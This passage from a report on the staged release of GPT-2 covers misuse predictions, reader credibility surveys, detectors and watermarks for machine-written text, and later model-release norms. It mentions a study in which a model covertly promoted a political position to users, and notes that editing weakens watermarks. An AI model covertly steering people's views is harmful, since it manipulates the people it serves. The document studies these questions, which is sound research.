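The predictions also missed a good deal. Clark thought that by 2024 the most disruptive use of language models was mass-producing poor-quality text to earn money online, which usually involves no malice. The four misuses OpenAI predicted did not include writing malicious software either, but 67.3% of the 832 accounts in a set of Anthropic's data had used AI for it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The use of AI for phishing had declined in the same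 data.

Propagandists who use a language model do not always use it mainly to write propaganda. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation behind a supposed research centre in Latin America. The centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to fake some leaked documents. OpenAI rated the operation's severity as Category 5, higher than any it had disrupted before. The operation's success seems to have depended much more on people and organisation than on machine-written text.

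### Why easy interfaces mattered

Clark says misuse was slow to start because few groups in the world had the skill to do what OpenAI had imagined "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2. The misuses became widespread only when products such as ChatGPT made language models very easy to use.

GPT-2 could only continue a text. To get usable comments from it, Weiss had to collect thousands of examples, fine-tune the model and throw away half of the output he read. With ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, a person can describe the comment they want in a sentence and ask for changes if it is wrong. Someone in the lowest tier can now do much of what once required a programmer from the middle tier. By 2026 even the top tier was harder to distinguish from the others. Anthropic wrote that a cyberattack's sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind it, because individuals could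 now run operations that had once needed a skilled team.

In November 2019, OpenAI had warned that someone would eventually offer a public service for producing text in bulk, though it could not predict when. It compared such a service to an app for face-swapping videos and to a program that let unskilled people knock websites offline.

In May 2019 a programmer named Adam King launched TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could try the released versions of GPT-2 in a web browser. Although the site made GPT-2 easy to use, OpenAI had still seen no significant move towards misuse six months later. OpenAI wrote that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages out of a language model without a lot of human supervision. Most people who might have wanted to misuse GPT-2 lacked a model that would reliably write what they asked for, and the version OpenAI was withholding could not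 do that either.

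## Tests of whether readers believed GPT-2's text

Most of what OpenAI learned about whether readers would believe GPT-2's news articles came from Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, a digital-rights advocate. Between July and October 2019 they ran three sets of surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

### Hand-picked articles about a seized ship

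The first survey used a New York Times article about North Korea's protest after the United States seized one of its cargo ships. Kreps and McCain describe the method in *Not Your Father's Bots*, a Foreign Affairs article reprinted in Majalla. They gave the first two paragraphs of the Times article to the public version of GPT-2, had it write 20 continuations and kept the three they found most convincing. Each of 500 people read the original opening, followed by either one of these three texts or the rest of the article, and said whether the story was credible.

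| What people read after the genuine opening | Share who found the story credible |
|---|---|
| The rest of the Times article | 83% |
| 355 million parameters, most credible text | 72% |
| 355 million parameters, least credible text | 58% |
| 355 million parameters, overall | about 66% |
| 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters | about 75% |

The last two figures come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The 72% is for the highest-scoring of three texts, and the 58% is for the lowest. The 66% looks like the average of all three, which it would be if the middle text scored 68%. In its August post, OpenAI quoted only the 72%, which it attributed to "one cohort".

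With 100 to 125 readers per text, two shares in this range must differ by about 10 or 11 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the real article and the best text from the 355-million-parameter model was only just larger than that, so the model's text was probably less credible. OpenAI called the larger models' texts "statistically similar" to the real article, which means only that chance could explain an eight-point gap in a survey of this size.

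OpenAI's report said in August that Kreps and McCain picked the best three or four of 20 texts, but in November that they picked the best two or three of 25. The texts printed in the *Appendix* (2020) to their later journal article explain most of the difference. Three came from the 355-million-parameter model and four from each larger model. Each set of four had two texts that continued a short opening and two that continued a longer one, so "two" and "four" can both be right, depending on whether one counts by opening or by model. It is unclear whether GPT-2 wrote 20 or 25 texts at a time, but either way readers saw only the best fifth or less.

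The selection was also less strict than it sounds. According to the *Appendix*, Kreps and McCain filtered out stories with obvious errors. One such story made the congressman Ted Lieu chairman of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. Another claimed that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, "is the initials of North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's father". Yet the appendix also lists both stories among the texts shown to readers. Even the least successful text convinced 58% of its readers.

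The survey made GPT-2's text easier to believe by giving it a true opening, and some readers may have already heard about the ship. Readers were therefore judging invented details about a real event, which are easier to believe than an invented event. The propagandist Kreps and McCain imagined would instead write a false opening and have GPT-2 fill in the rest.

### Articles that nobody had selected

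In October Kreps and McCain tested stories without first having a person select them. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same Times article. A short program deleted advertisements, invitations to subscribe and unfinished last sentences, but rejected no stories. For each model, about 200 people then each read a different story.

Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three marks and scaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The appendix does not give the spread of the scores, but its figures on how closely the three answers agreed imply a standard deviation of about two points. That is enough to estimate how uncertain each gain is:

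| Model | Average score | Gain over the previous model | Approximate 95% range for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 | 0.26 to 1.04 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 | −0.19 to 0.57 |

Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the second produced less than a third of the first's gain. A gain of 0.19 would result if about one reader in five had given one of the three answers one more mark.

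### Why readers excused the errors

Kreps and McCain also asked readers what they considered when judging a story's credibility. Many said they could not follow a logical thread. Some noticed mistakes or missing sources but still found the story credible because it seemed plausible. Larger models scored better mainly on accuracy. Believability mattered more to the overall judgement but changed less with model size, which helps to explain why the gaps between the models were not larger.

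Readers seem to have judged the stories by how they expected the people in them to behave. One wrote, "All bets are off with Trump as president". Another found a story believable because it fitted North Korea's usual behaviour. Readers who expect a government to behave strangely do not become suspicious when they read a strange claim about it. About half the respondents were Democrats, compared with about a third of Americans, so the respondents may have been especially ready to believe odd stories about Trump's foreign policy.

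Other readers judged the text by its form, mentioning "specifics and quotes" or saying that a story seemed well researched. Language models can easily invent names and quotations, and readers can check them only by consulting other sources. People taking a paid survey have little reason to do so, especially when the questions call the text a "news story".

Some readers caught the mistakes. One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author. They read the stories in October 2019, eight months after the announcement of GPT-2 made headlines, so they had apparently not learned from OpenAI's publicity to consider that possibility.

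### Did the last step add little risk?

In November OpenAI wrote that the gain in credibility from the 774-million-parameter model to the largest "seems low". The average gain of 0.19 supports that, but the survey was too small to confirm it. The true gain could have been zero, or 0.57, which is almost as much as the measured gain from the step before. Even the slowdown is uncertain, because chance could have produced the 0.46 difference between the two gains. A gain of 0.19 would have needed about 800 readers per model to reach statistical significance. Kreps and McCain presumed that it would become significant with more respondents.

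An average also matters less to someone who can discard bad texts. Thirty-eight readers gave the largest model's stories a 9 or a 10, compared with 28 for the 774-million-parameter model's. This difference could also be chance, but it suggests that the largest model's advantage lay in its best stories, which a careful propagandist would select. However, the first survey compared the best texts directly and found the two models about equal, and one text from the smaller model scored higher than the real article.

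If 17% of people doubt a genuine Times article, there is also a limit to how credible a model's text can seem. A better model therefore cannot gain much on this test, even if it is much better at other things. The second survey did not include the real article, so it cannot show how close the models were to that limit.

OpenAI's inference is fairly sound for mass-produced, unedited news stories, where even a gain of 0.57 out of 10 would be modest. It is weaker as a general argument for release. Readers had scored one article about North Korea, but nobody had compared how well the two models could write comments, imitate a particular person or keep to a message.

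### Belief without persuasion

A year after the final release, the journal article *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported the surveys along with a third experiment. Brundage worked at OpenAI, but Kreps paid for the research herself.

The added experiment, from September 2019, is the most relevant to propaganda because it measured readers' opinions as well as how credible they found the story. Its 1,506 respondents read about a caravan of Central American migrants. The story began like an article from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the Associated Press or the right-leaning Fox News. Some respondents read the original, some read a continuation by the largest GPT-2, and others read the same continuation with a warning that it might contain false or AI-generated content. Two people had ranked 20 outputs to find the best continuation, but the chosen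 texts still had oddities, such as a mention of the Ukrainian president Poroshenko near the end of the Associated Press version, a report from the Mexican border.

According to Kreps and colleagues, people found stories that suited their politics more credible, even without seeing the outlet's name. The warning made both Republicans and Democrats doubt the Huffington Post story, but it didn't change Democrats' view of the Fox News story, which they hardly believed anyway. None of the stories changed attitudes to immigration, and Kreps and colleagues concluded that a story can sound credible without persuading readers.

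This was probably the best evidence OpenAI could have offered for releasing the model, but its November post cited only the credibility scores. However, everyone in the experiment read a story about migrants, so it could compare the effects of different stories but not measure the effect of reading one against reading none. Each of the nine groups also had only about 167 people, too few for a small difference between two groups to be detected.

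Propagandists may not be trying to change people's minds. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain argue that Russia's Internet Research Agency tried in 2016 to entrench Americans' existing views. They add that a flood of text might make people stop listening to the news. Propaganda could achieve either aim without changing anyone's mind, but the surveys did not test whether GPT-2's text would do so.

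### Grover against human propaganda

Propagandists would mostly use a language model to replace their own writers, so the Times may be the wrong standard. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) compared articles by the largest version of their model, Grover, with human-written propaganda. They had Grover write new articles from the headlines and other details of articles on sites such as Infowars and Natural News, and did the same with mainstream news. Three paid raters judged each article, and there were 100 articles of each kind.

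Raters gave propaganda written by humans an average of 2.19 out of 3 for overall trustworthiness, and Grover's versions 2.42. Grover did not match human journalists on mainstream news, so its higher score on propaganda may be due as much to the propagandists' weak writing as to the quality of its own. The question also favoured style, since it asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source.

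Grover's propaganda articles read more smoothly than the human ones but matched their headlines slightly less well. Raters scored the match at 2.64 out of 3 for Grover and 2.85 for the human articles. Grover was still better suited to this task than GPT-2 because it was trained on news and could follow a headline. The result therefore shows more about what a determined group could build for itself than about what GPT-2 could do unaltered.

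### Reach, cost and later experiments

None of these studies measured how far a fake article would spread. In the first survey, about a quarter of the people who read the real Times article said they would share it on social media, and the figure for GPT-2's least credible text did not differ significantly. This suggests that credibility has little to do with sharing, although people may not do what they say in a survey.

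Nor did anyone measure how much work each text took. If reading a text takes two minutes (an invented figure), choosing three out of 20 takes 40 minutes, or about 13 minutes per usable article. The October survey suggests that a propagandist could skip this step and still get moderately credible stories, so each extra article would take very little work.

Researchers have since measured persuasion directly, mostly through conversations with much more capable models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) helps to explain why GPT-2's articles changed nobody's attitudes. It found that models instructed to argue for one side clearly shifted people's expressed attitudes, while models that merely discussed the topic had no detectable effect. GPT-2 could not follow such instructions. Model size is also only one possible source of persuasive power. *The Levers of Political Persuasion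 with Conversational AI* (2025) tested size alongside eight ways of prompting a model and three ways of training one to persuade, while the GPT-2 surveys compared only sizes.

Current models can be more persuasive than people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an August 2025 experiment on immigration and the minimum wage in which four leading models moved opinions by an average of 0.203 points on the study's scale, against 0.135 for human persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with professional political canvassers, using 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, and the models were again more persuasive. Models can also influence actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models urged people to sign real British petitions, and researchers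 also measured donations.

These experiments mostly measure what happens when someone chooses to talk about politics with a machine. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a model that covertly promoted a position on universal basic income over two months of use. The researchers estimate that this would shift a vote by one percentage point, with a 95% range from −1.6 to 3.7. A single open conversation on the subject had about ten times the effect on attitudes, moving people by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. A fake article in a news feed gets less attention than either a conversation or a story in a paid survey, so even the modest effects in the GPT-2 surveys may overstate such an article's effect.

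## Tests of whether software could detect GPT-2's text

None of the readers in Cornell's October survey suggested that a machine had written the stories, so website operators who wanted to keep out GPT-2's text could not rely on users to notice it. Software can detect patterns that readers miss, such as a slight overuse of common words. Researchers tested three kinds of detector in 2019.

### How the detectors worked

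The simplest detectors count words. OpenAI published one in May 2019 that scores each word and each pair of neighbouring words in a text, giving high scores to those that are frequent in that text but rare in others. It learns from many examples labelled as human or GPT-2 how much each score should count towards either verdict. It ignores meaning, and it ignores word order beyond those pairs.

Another kind of detector uses a language model's probabilities. It runs GPT-2 over a finished text and records the probability the model gives each word. A person might continue "The train was late, so she missed her" with "sister's speech", which would be far less probable than "connection". Text generated by choosing among the most probable words contains few such improbable words, so the detector labels a text machine-written if it is too predictable overall.

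The most elaborate kind of detector is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to classify text as human- or machine-written instead of predicting a word. OpenAI used RoBERTa, a Facebook model that learns by filling in hidden words, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap, while GPT-2 uses only the words that come before.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* gives these results. Half of the test texts were human, so guessing would score 50%.

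| Detector | Text to detect | Sampling method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Smallest GPT-2 | Whole list of words | 88% |
| Word counts | Largest GPT-2 | Whole list of words | 74% |
| Word counts | Smallest GPT-2 | 40 likeliest words | 97% |
| Word counts | Largest GPT-2 | 40 likeliest words | 93% |
| Largest GPT-2's own probabilities | GPT-2 | 40 likeliest words | 83–85% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Largest GPT-2 | Several methods | about 95% |

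A detector that counted words worked better than one that used the probabilities a model with 1.5 billion parameters assigned to the text. But with unrestricted sampling, the word-counting detector's error rate rose from 12% on text from the smallest GPT-2 to 26% on text from the largest. This increase was a better reason for caution about the largest model than Cornell's surveys were. OpenAI expected detection to get even harder as models grew.

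### What changed the accuracy

Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. The RoBERTa detector's accuracy passed 90% at roughly 70 English words, longer than many social media comments. Training it on texts of random length improved its accuracy on short ones.

The sampling method mattered even more. Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely words, leaves out rare words that people use. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) found that the 500 most common words and word fragments could make up as much as 80% of top-k text. In human writing, it took at least 1,100 to reach that share.

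A newer method, nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. In the late train example, a total of 80% would keep "connection", "flight" and "meeting". The program might keep only one word when the next word is nearly certain, or hundreds when many would fit. The resulting text has a more natural mix of common and rare words.

Ippolito and colleagues compared these methods using the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They fine-tuned Google's BERT, a forerunner of RoBERTa, as a detector and tested university students who had first gone through ten examples as a group. Each passage was 192 words or word fragments long.

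| Sampling method | Software's accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 likeliest words | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus sampling | 81% | 77% |
| Whole list of words | 79% | 71% |

The top-k text was the easiest for software to detect and the hardest for people. Cutting out unlikely words removes the odd phrases and contradictions that people notice, but it distorts the word frequencies that software measures. Raters on Mechanical Turk, who had no practice, did no better than guessing.

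A detector can also fail completely on text from a sampling method it wasn't trained on. In OpenAI's tests, a RoBERTa detector trained only on top-k text from the largest GPT-2 scored 99.1% on other top-k text from that model, but 50.2% on text sampled without restrictions. When OpenAI trained it on nucleus samples instead, it scored between 94% and 97% on text from all three methods. The overall figure of 95% therefore depends on training the detector on suitable examples.

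Fine-tuning the generator also made detection harder. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and used the original model's probabilities to detect the output, accuracy fell to 76%. Grover's detector missed most of the text from versions of GPT-2 that Middlebury had fine-tuned to produce extremist writing.

### Why 95% was not enough

Almost all the posts on a typical website in 2019 came from people, so a detector with even a small error rate would wrongly flag many of them. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of both the machine-written posts and the human ones. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts and 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so only 16% of its 59,000 flags would be correct.

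If a share π of the posts is machine-written and the detector is right about a share a of each kind, the share of correct flags is aπ / (aπ + (1 − a)(1 − π)). For the same million posts, higher accuracy gives:

| Accuracy on each kind of post | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
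| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. The calculation shows why this requirement was reasonable for a site acting on individual posts.

That standard is stricter than some other purposes require. If a detector caught only half of the machine-written posts but wrongly flagged just one human post in 10,000, 98% of its flags would be correct. The share of machine-written text also matters. Weiss's generated comments made up 55% of the Medicaid consultation, and a detector with 95% accuracy would have been correct in about 96% of its flags there. In practice it would probably have done worse, because the comments were short and came from a fine-tuned model.

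OpenAI concluded that websites should combine detectors with human judgement and metadata (information other than the text itself), such as how quickly someone wrote a post, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. Large platforms already relied on such signals against spam, and the signals work equally well whether a person or a program wrote the text. OpenAI found this somewhat reassuring but did not think metadata would solve the problem.

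### Grover and the case for releasing generators

Zellers and colleagues built Grover to study a contest between an adversary, who publishes generated articles, and a verifier, who tries to detect them with plenty of genuine news but few examples of the adversary's articles. A website that has just closed a fake account is in roughly the verifier's position.

Grover's training data was 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. The model learned to write any missing part of an article (web domain, date, authors, headline or body) from the other parts. Collecting the data cost about $10,000 and training about $25,000.

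To make a detector, the team fine-tuned a copy of Grover on 5,000 human and 5,000 machine-written articles. They used a copy saved at an earlier point in training than the generator, so that the two were not identical. They then tested it on 8,000 other articles, all based on news from April 2019, after Grover's training data ended. These are the results for text by the largest Grover:

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
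|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, medium | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText, which counts short runs of words | 11 million | 63.8% |

In their summary, Zellers and colleagues compare Grover's 92% accuracy with 73% for the best existing detectors. But much of that gap comes from size, since the largest Grover had over four times as many parameters as any rival. At equal size, Grover beat GPT-2 by about nine percentage points, and some of that lead may have come from its training on news.

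The team attributed Grover's success to a generator having the best information about which words its own sampling method leaves out. Suppose a program draws only from the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability. If each word a person writes has an independent 90% chance of falling in that range, the chance that the first 100 all do is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. A text whose words all fall in that range is therefore almost certainly generated. A different model would calculate slightly different ranges and could miss the pattern.

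Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself, and that keeping such models private would leave people with little protection. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers added that a serious adversary could easily afford to train a larger model, so researchers needed strong generators to study before that happened. He thought that limiting researchers to a restricted interface would either fail to stop misuse or hinder their work.

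OpenAI's results contradicted the central claim. RoBERTa has a different design from GPT-2 and cannot easily write an article, but after fine-tuning it consistently detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of similar size did. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) also describes later work with RoBERTa as contradicting the Grover team. However, OpenAI's experiment differed in several ways from the one by Zellers and colleagues, who tested BERT on news before RoBERTa existed. OpenAI tested RoBERTa on general web text.

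If OpenAI is right, defenders mainly need a large supply of a generator's text, which its developer can publish without releasing the weights. OpenAI had published such text in May, including some from the version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. But a detector trained on text from one sampling method may fail on text from another, and defenders with the weights can produce whatever examples they need. That is still a good reason to release a generator, though a weaker one than if only the generator could detect its own text.

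The 92% figure also overstates Grover's protection against an adversary's private model. When the detector had only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover to learn from, it did little better than guessing. Adding articles from the medium version raised its accuracy to about 78%. Detection sometimes carried over to another model, as Zellers reported that Grover could flag GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without having trained on any. The team warned on the project's website, *Grover* (2019), that the detector was "not a panacea" and might do worse in practice.

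*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* accepts that releasing a generator can help defenders, but argues that it also enables misuse and that the defences can fail. The Grover team evidently partly agreed, since until September it shared its largest model only with research teams that applied, more than 30 of them by July. Zellers was unhappy that his group had made up the rules alone, and suggested that reviewers might vote on whether to release a risky model.

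### GLTR, a tool for human readers

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), by three researchers at Harvard and IBM, describes a website that helps readers judge for themselves whether a machine wrote a text. The site colours each word by its rank in a language model's list of predictions. Words ranked in the top 10 are green, 11 to 100 yellow, 101 to 1,000 red, and the rest purple. GPT-2's unicorn story, which OpenAI had published, came out mostly green and yellow, with hardly any red and no purple. A New York Times article had far more red and purple.

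The researchers tested GLTR on 35 students in a class on language processing. Each student had 90 seconds to judge five texts without the colours and five with them. In each set of five, two texts came from GPT-2, two from the New York Times, and one from a Washington Post program that writes routine reports. The colours raised accuracy from 54.2% to 72.3%.

Three in five of the texts were machine-written, so a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%, which is better than the class did without GLTR. The students had a short tutorial between the rounds, and no comparison group had the tutorial without the colours, so some of the 18-point gain may have come from the tutorial or from practice. GLTR did seem to teach the students what to look for. Some noticed, for example, that the unicorn story keeps repeating the name Pérez and never uses "he" for him.

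GLTR's method was less reliable when the human text resembled GPT-2's training data. Gehrmann and colleagues had compared GPT-2's output with children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts, and reported a score of 0.87 for automatic detection from the four colours, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ippolito and colleagues used ordinary web pages as the human text and got 0.52 to 0.56. GLTR can also raise suspicion that a text is machine-written, but it is hard to be confident from its colours that a text is not, according to *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), a survey of the field.

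### What the research needed from OpenAI

Little of this work required access to the withheld weights. GLTR ran on the smallest GPT-2, public since February, and its developers tested it on samples that OpenAI had published from the largest model. The Grover team trained its own generator. From May, anyone could repeat OpenAI's word-count experiment with the published texts. Ippolito and colleagues needed weights to choose the sampling method and the opening word, but they used a model that became public in August.

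OpenAI's RoBERTa detector is the main exception. OpenAI trained it on nucleus samples, which were not in the May collection, so outsiders could not have built the same detector for the largest GPT-2 before November. The University of Texas, one of OpenAI's partners, also needed weights for its work on detecting text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, but OpenAI's November report includes no results from that work.

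The delay gave these researchers time. There were no detectors built for GPT-2 in February, and there were several by November. A full release in February would have let more people work on detection, perhaps faster, but anyone who wanted to misuse the largest model would have had it in the meantime.

The delay helped websites less than it helped researchers. OpenAI published its best detector on the same day as the largest model, so nobody outside the company had time to start using it before the model was released. OpenAI also acknowledged that people with access to the detector could use it to get better at evading detection.

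### Later detectors and watermarks

OpenAI's detector is still available on Hugging Face's *openai-community* page, alongside other historical models. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced its successor, a detector for text from many models. In a deliberately difficult test, the new detector caught 26% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. Among the same million posts as before, fewer than 3% of the posts it flagged would be machine-written. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023, less than six months after its release, because of its low accuracy.

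Developers have since turned to watermarks. The developer slightly changes how a model chooses its words, and a detector measures how strongly a passage shows the resulting pattern (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*). This works only if the developer controls the program that picks the words. People who run a downloaded model can use their own program, so OpenAI could not have relied on a watermark once it had released GPT-2's weights. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* lists openly available models among the method's difficulties.

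The Decoder reported that by 2024 OpenAI had a text watermark that insiders described as 99.9% effective on long enough passages, but had not released it. An internal survey had found that the watermark would put off almost a third of ChatGPT users. In *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI gave other reasons for not releasing it, including the risk of stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language. The company also noted that even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them across a large volume of text.

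The EU's AI Act then required providers operating in the EU to mark generated text so that machines can recognise it. According to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026), this requirement applied immediately to systems launched after 2 August 2026 and from 2 December to older ones. In August, Anthropic announced a watermark for future Claude models. In October, OpenAI said it would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

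In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80% of passages of 200 words or word fragments when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. If all the machine-written posts in the earlier example carried this watermark, about 45% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. That is better than the GPT-2 detector's 16%, but well short of what OpenAI had called for in 2019. Editing also weakens the watermark, with detection dropping to 17% after a quarter of the words are changed.

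A watermark also cannot settle whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Text without a watermark may come from an unmarked model, as Southern (2026) points out in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Claude's watermark appears even in text that the model has only proofread, according to Stan (2026) in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*.

On the day the EU's grace period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large companies were still struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, who had worked on OpenAI's 2023 detector, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective way to detect the marked text.

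## How other developers released their models afterwards

Many developers have delayed or restricted a model since 2019, but not necessarily because of GPT-2. Some wanted to sell access, and others had found a specific danger or were obeying a government. A developer's own statement that it was following OpenAI's example, or reacting to it, is much better evidence of a precedent than the delay or restriction itself. Most such statements date from 2019 and 2020.

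### Publication norms from 2019 to 2021

OpenAI soon claimed some influence, writing in its August 2019 post that Hugging Face and the makers of Grover had "explicitly adopted similar staged release approaches". DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had mentioned GPT-2 in June when it discussed why publication norms matter for models that generate content. AI21 defended its small public model by pointing out that it was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover.

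AI21's limit and Hugging Face's promise to wait for OpenAI both depended on what others had released. A developer can follow such a rule without examining its own model, and the limit rises whenever someone else publishes a larger one. The Grover team did more, since it analysed how an adversary might use its model and discussed the findings with other researchers. But most of these developers seem to have concluded from GPT-2 in 2019 that they should not be the first to release, which is easier than testing a model for danger.

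OpenAI had also learned how little laboratories knew about each other's work. Before the announcement, it was unsure whether or when other groups would build similar models. Nine months later, it was still "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Asking was awkward because it meant talking candidly about unreleased products, and OpenAI often did not know whom to ask.

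A laboratory's ignorance of its competitors' progress matters because a delay achieves little if one of them is about to publish an equivalent model. Suppose five other groups each have a 20% chance (an invented figure) of releasing one within six months. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A laboratory that knows about only three of the groups would put the chance at 51%, and might choose a delay it would otherwise have thought pointless. OpenAI recommended that laboratories try new ways of communicating before publication, but it did not explain why competitors would want to reveal their progress.

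The Partnership on AI had more success in turning GPT-2 into a lasting project. In June 2019 it began work with OpenAI on questions that researchers could ask themselves before publishing, and by November some members were trying out the process. A steering committee from the Partnership advised Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon on a contest for detecting faked videos. Salesforce used the process, which GPT-2 had helped to inspire, when it decided to publish CTRL. It still published CTRL before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2.

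In 2021 the Partnership on AI published six recommendations. It asked researchers to report the possible harms of their work in their papers and to discuss such harms routinely. It asked research managers to review possible harms earlier in a project and to praise staff who pointed them out. It asked conferences and journals to add possible harms to their peer review criteria and to set up a separate review for risky papers.

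None of the six recommendations specified when a laboratory should hold back a trained model, for how long, or who should get early access. They mostly concerned papers, but OpenAI had published the GPT-2 paper on the first day, and the dispute was about the weights. The project can fairly be traced to GPT-2, and it may have made researchers more willing to talk about misuse. By the time it published its recommendations, though, OpenAI had stopped releasing the weights of its leading language models.

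### GPT-3 and hosted access

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. From 11 June, developers could apply to use it through an API, an interface that let their programs send text to GPT-3 and receive a continuation. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers, so customers never had a copy of the model.

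OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing this kind of hosted access over open weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. Models this large were so expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights. Finally, OpenAI could respond to misuse of a hosted model, but it could not adjust access to an open model that "turns out to have harmful applications".

The same announcement included a question about what OpenAI would do to prevent misuse, given its earlier statements about GPT-2. OpenAI answered that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is open, and that with the API it could limit access to approved customers and uses. So it presented hosted access partly as a remedy for a weakness in its own earlier method. The two methods differ in several ways:

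| | Staged release of weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | Impossible once people have copies | Possible at any time |
| Forbidding some uses | Through a licence or a request, which people can ignore | By refusing requests or closing accounts |
| Noticing misuse | Only if it becomes visible elsewhere | The developer can inspect what customers do |
| Outside research | Anyone can inspect and alter the released models | Researchers need the developer's permission |

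OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live and was most wary of those that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Developers could make these safer by, for example, having a person check the output or limiting its length and topics. OpenAI could also change such rules later, as it did with its limits on length.

Outside researchers still had limited access. OpenAI offered academics access to GPT-3, but by September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants and was starting with a very small number of researchers. Its first academic partners included the Middlebury Institute, which had already studied GPT-2. Hosting the model made it technically easy to add researchers, but OpenAI still had to decide which ones to trust.

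OpenAI's commercial motive was clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted the company's earlier fear of misuse with its new wish to sell the technology. Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, before OpenAI had released the two largest versions of GPT-2, and it got an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. TechTalks reported that Microsoft had also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and that there were clear signs OpenAI was becoming at least partly a product company.

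In a 2024 comment to a US government agency, OpenAI described its release decisions as a series of decisions about safety. It said that seeing no significant misuse of GPT-2 had made it confident enough to release the weights, and that it faced the question again with the much more capable GPT-3. This account is consistent with the reasons OpenAI gave in 2020 but incomplete, because revenue came first on that list. Safety also does not easily explain why OpenAI released no other open-weight language model until August 2025, when anyone had been able to download models better than GPT-3 for about two years.

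Hosted access did not stop people from making copies either. Connor Leahy, who had withheld his weak copy of GPT-2, helped found the volunteer group EleutherAI in 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. In February 2022 the group published a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Leahy now argued that safety researchers outside large companies needed such models. He had not necessarily changed his mind about caution, but he did not keep later models private as he had in 2019.

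### The leak of Stable Diffusion

Some developers still wanted to release weights in stages. In August 2022 Stability AI introduced Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. It planned to give the weights to researchers first and to everyone later. The first stage began on 10 August, but a copy soon leaked onto the anonymous forum 4chan, before Stability AI released the weights publicly on 22 August.

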